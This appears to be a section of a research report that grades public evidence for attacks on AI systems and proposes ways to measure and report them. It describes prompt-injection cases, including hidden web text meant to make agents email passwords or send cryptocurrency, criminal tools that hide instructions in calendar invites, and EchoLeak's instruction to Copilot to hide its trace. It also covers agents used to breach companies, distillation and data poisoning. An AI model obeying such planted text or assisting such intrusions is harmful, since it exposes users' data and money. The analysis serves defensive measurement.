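In the table below, "confirmed harm" means somebody has reported a loss or intrusion. "Observed attempts" means real attackers have tried the attack, but the results are unknown. "Demonstration only" means the evidence comes from researchers.

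| Attack | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and code flaws around AI systems | The Salesloft Drift thefts; the Hugging Face intrusion | Confirmed harm |
| Misuse of a model by its user | Break-ins at dozens of organisations in 2026 | Confirmed harm, though to people outside the AI system |
| Copying or leaking a model | Distillation campaigns against Claude; leaked weights | Confirmed leaks; the distillation evidence comes mainly from Anthropic |
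| Malicious agent extensions | Harmful skills found on public marketplaces | Observed attempts |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions on websites; tools for sale | Observed attempts |
| Poisoned training data in language models | Experiments such as the 250-document study | Demonstration only |

*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one person used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work.

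In both cases the criminal used AI as a tool, and the victims didn't need to be using AI themselves. The cases are relevant because safeguards against misuse are supposed to stop models from helping with such crimes. The beginner's vague prompts also suggest that a criminal may not need an elaborate jailbreak. By contrast, researchers found the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

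The distillation campaigns are the best counterexample to the claim that software flaws cause most real harm. If Anthropic's account is right, the losses from these campaigns occurred outside the laboratory, and fixing every bug in Claude's code would have prevented few of them. The losses are commercial and hard to value.

### Injected instructions on the open web

Google's researchers looked for prompt injections by searching for known patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the early matches were false alarms from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, according to Google. The researchers used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reports.

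The genuine injections included harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance for them, and efforts to improve a site's search ranking. Some were malicious, including one written to make an agent email files containing passwords and access keys. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as finding no significant number of advanced attacks. They concluded that criminals were not yet making large-scale use of the working methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

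Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which also covers findings from the security company Forcepoint, has a more alarmed tone than Google's account. Both can be accurate if the attack is still rare but becoming more common. Google's search also had large gaps. It left out social media, had no access to private email or documents, and relied on patterns the researchers already knew.

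*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These are clearly criminal attempts, but they succeed only if an agent with access to money visits one of the sites and obeys the text.

### Criminals selling injection tools

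Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that write prompt injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The tools hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations or web pages, and sellers also discuss using online advertisements. Calendar invitations are particularly worrying because they can enter someone's calendar before that person accepts them, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the hidden instructions.

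Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that one of the PDF examples would work as its author intended. An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that the tool works or that anyone has bought it.

The company sells email security, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but it concedes that criminals have attacked AI systems less than many security managers expected. It guesses that tricking people still works well enough. It adds that most reports of prompt injection come from researchers. The one concrete exception is a scam page from earlier in 2026, which contained hidden text intended to get the page past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

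In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a new report every day on flaws in AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the reports both fantastic and horrifying. A year later, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days, each in a different way. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and an agent's saved memory. Criminals therefore don't lack methods, and if they are holding back, it is probably because they still have easier ways to make money.

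### What a security company can see

Trend Micro, Zscaler and Proofpoint all sell protection against the dangers they describe. Their findings may still be true, but data from a security company's customers can be used to establish only some things, such as that an attack exists, when it first appeared and how its wording has changed.

A security company's count of detected attacks can't show what share of all companies are affected, because its customers aren't a random sample and have at least one protection that other companies may lack. The count also may not show whether an attack worked. A product that scans incoming email can detect a hidden instruction, but not what the assistant did after reading it. If the count doubles in a year, the company may have improved its detector or signed up more customers. A detection rate per million messages, for the same customers and the same detector,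 would be much more useful than a total.

### What experts expect and companies disclose

Opinion surveys can cover risks that have no recorded incidents yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 per cent if companies and governments took no new measures. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

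Attacks on AI systems were not among the five risks that the panel still put above 10 per cent once companies and governments had taken practical, affordable measures. All 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more, so the panel's average for these attacks must be between 5 and 10 per cent. That is still very high for a catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." The category also includes flaws in hardware and programming tools, so the estimate can't be used to separate residual risk from ordinary bugs.

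The experts disagreed along the same lines as the main views. One argued that the vulnerability is in the system around the model and that whoever deploys that system should secure it. Another blamed an architecture that processes every prompt the same way, whoever wrote it, and expected outside safeguards to fail sometimes.

Company documents contain even less information about actual attacks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 15 acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems as a risk, and 35 acknowledged AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The paper estimates that 2.4 per cent of the top 1,000 acknowledge the first risk and 16.1 per cent the second.

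The split between the 15 companies and the other 85 doesn't show which had been attacked or which were safe because, as the researchers point out, a company may manage a risk privately or mention one for appearances. The sample also leaves out private companies, which then included some of the leading AI developers. The researchers want companies to report on a standard set of risks and say what they are doing about each. That would make the documents easier to compare, but a company could acknowledge the same risk every year without revealing whether any incident had occurred.

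### Why a short record is hard to interpret

Suppose that S attacks succeed in a year, victims notice a share d of them, and they report a share r of those they notice. The public record then contains

S × d × r

cases. If the record shows 20 cases and victims notice half of the attacks and report half of those, there were 80 successful attacks. If they notice 2 per cent and report a tenth of those, there were 10,000.

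Victims notice some attacks far more often than others. A company finds out quickly when criminals have encrypted its files, because the criminals demand money. An EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. A backdoored model can behave normally for years. The grades in the table therefore partly reflect how easy each attack is to notice, and the lack of confirmed poisoning cases is very weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

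There is better reason to think that serious prompt injection attacks have been rare, at least on public websites. Google's search didn't rely on victims noticing attacks, and it found few sophisticated attempts. Proofpoint's explanation is also plausible, since a criminal who can fool an employee has little need to fool the employee's AI assistant. Neither point is much evidence about targeted email attacks, where an attacker would send the injection to a few people and leave nothing on the web.

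### Reporting rules that would help

A rule that only required companies to report the attacks they found would reward those that didn't look. A better rule would also measure how well companies detect attacks. Those that run agents at scale could have an outside team plant harmless test attacks without warning the security staff, then publish the share that staff or monitoring caught. A company that caught 90 per cent of the planted attacks and found two real ones in a year would probably be fairly safe, but finding only two would be almost no evidence of safety if it had caught 5 per cent.

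Two independent searches of the same records would give another estimate. If the first finds a cases, the second finds b, and c appear in both, the total is roughly

a × b / c

Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 40 successful injections, and an outside audit of the same sessions finds 30. If 20 appear in both sets, the total is about 60, and the company is catching most of them. If only three appear in both, the total is about 400. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, so the auditors should use different methods from the company's.

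Either approach needs records that link each of an agent's actions to the material it had just read. Without them, an investigator can see that the assistant sent a file but can't tell whether this was an attack or ordinary use. Reports should also give the number of sessions, so that readers can distinguish ten successful attacks in a thousand sessions from ten in a billion.

Each report of an attack should list the attack's steps separately and identify those that needed a flaw in code. A report on EchoLeak would then list a deceived model, a faulty filter and an overly trusted service. After a few years of such reports, researchers could count how many real attacks a complete set of patches would have stopped.
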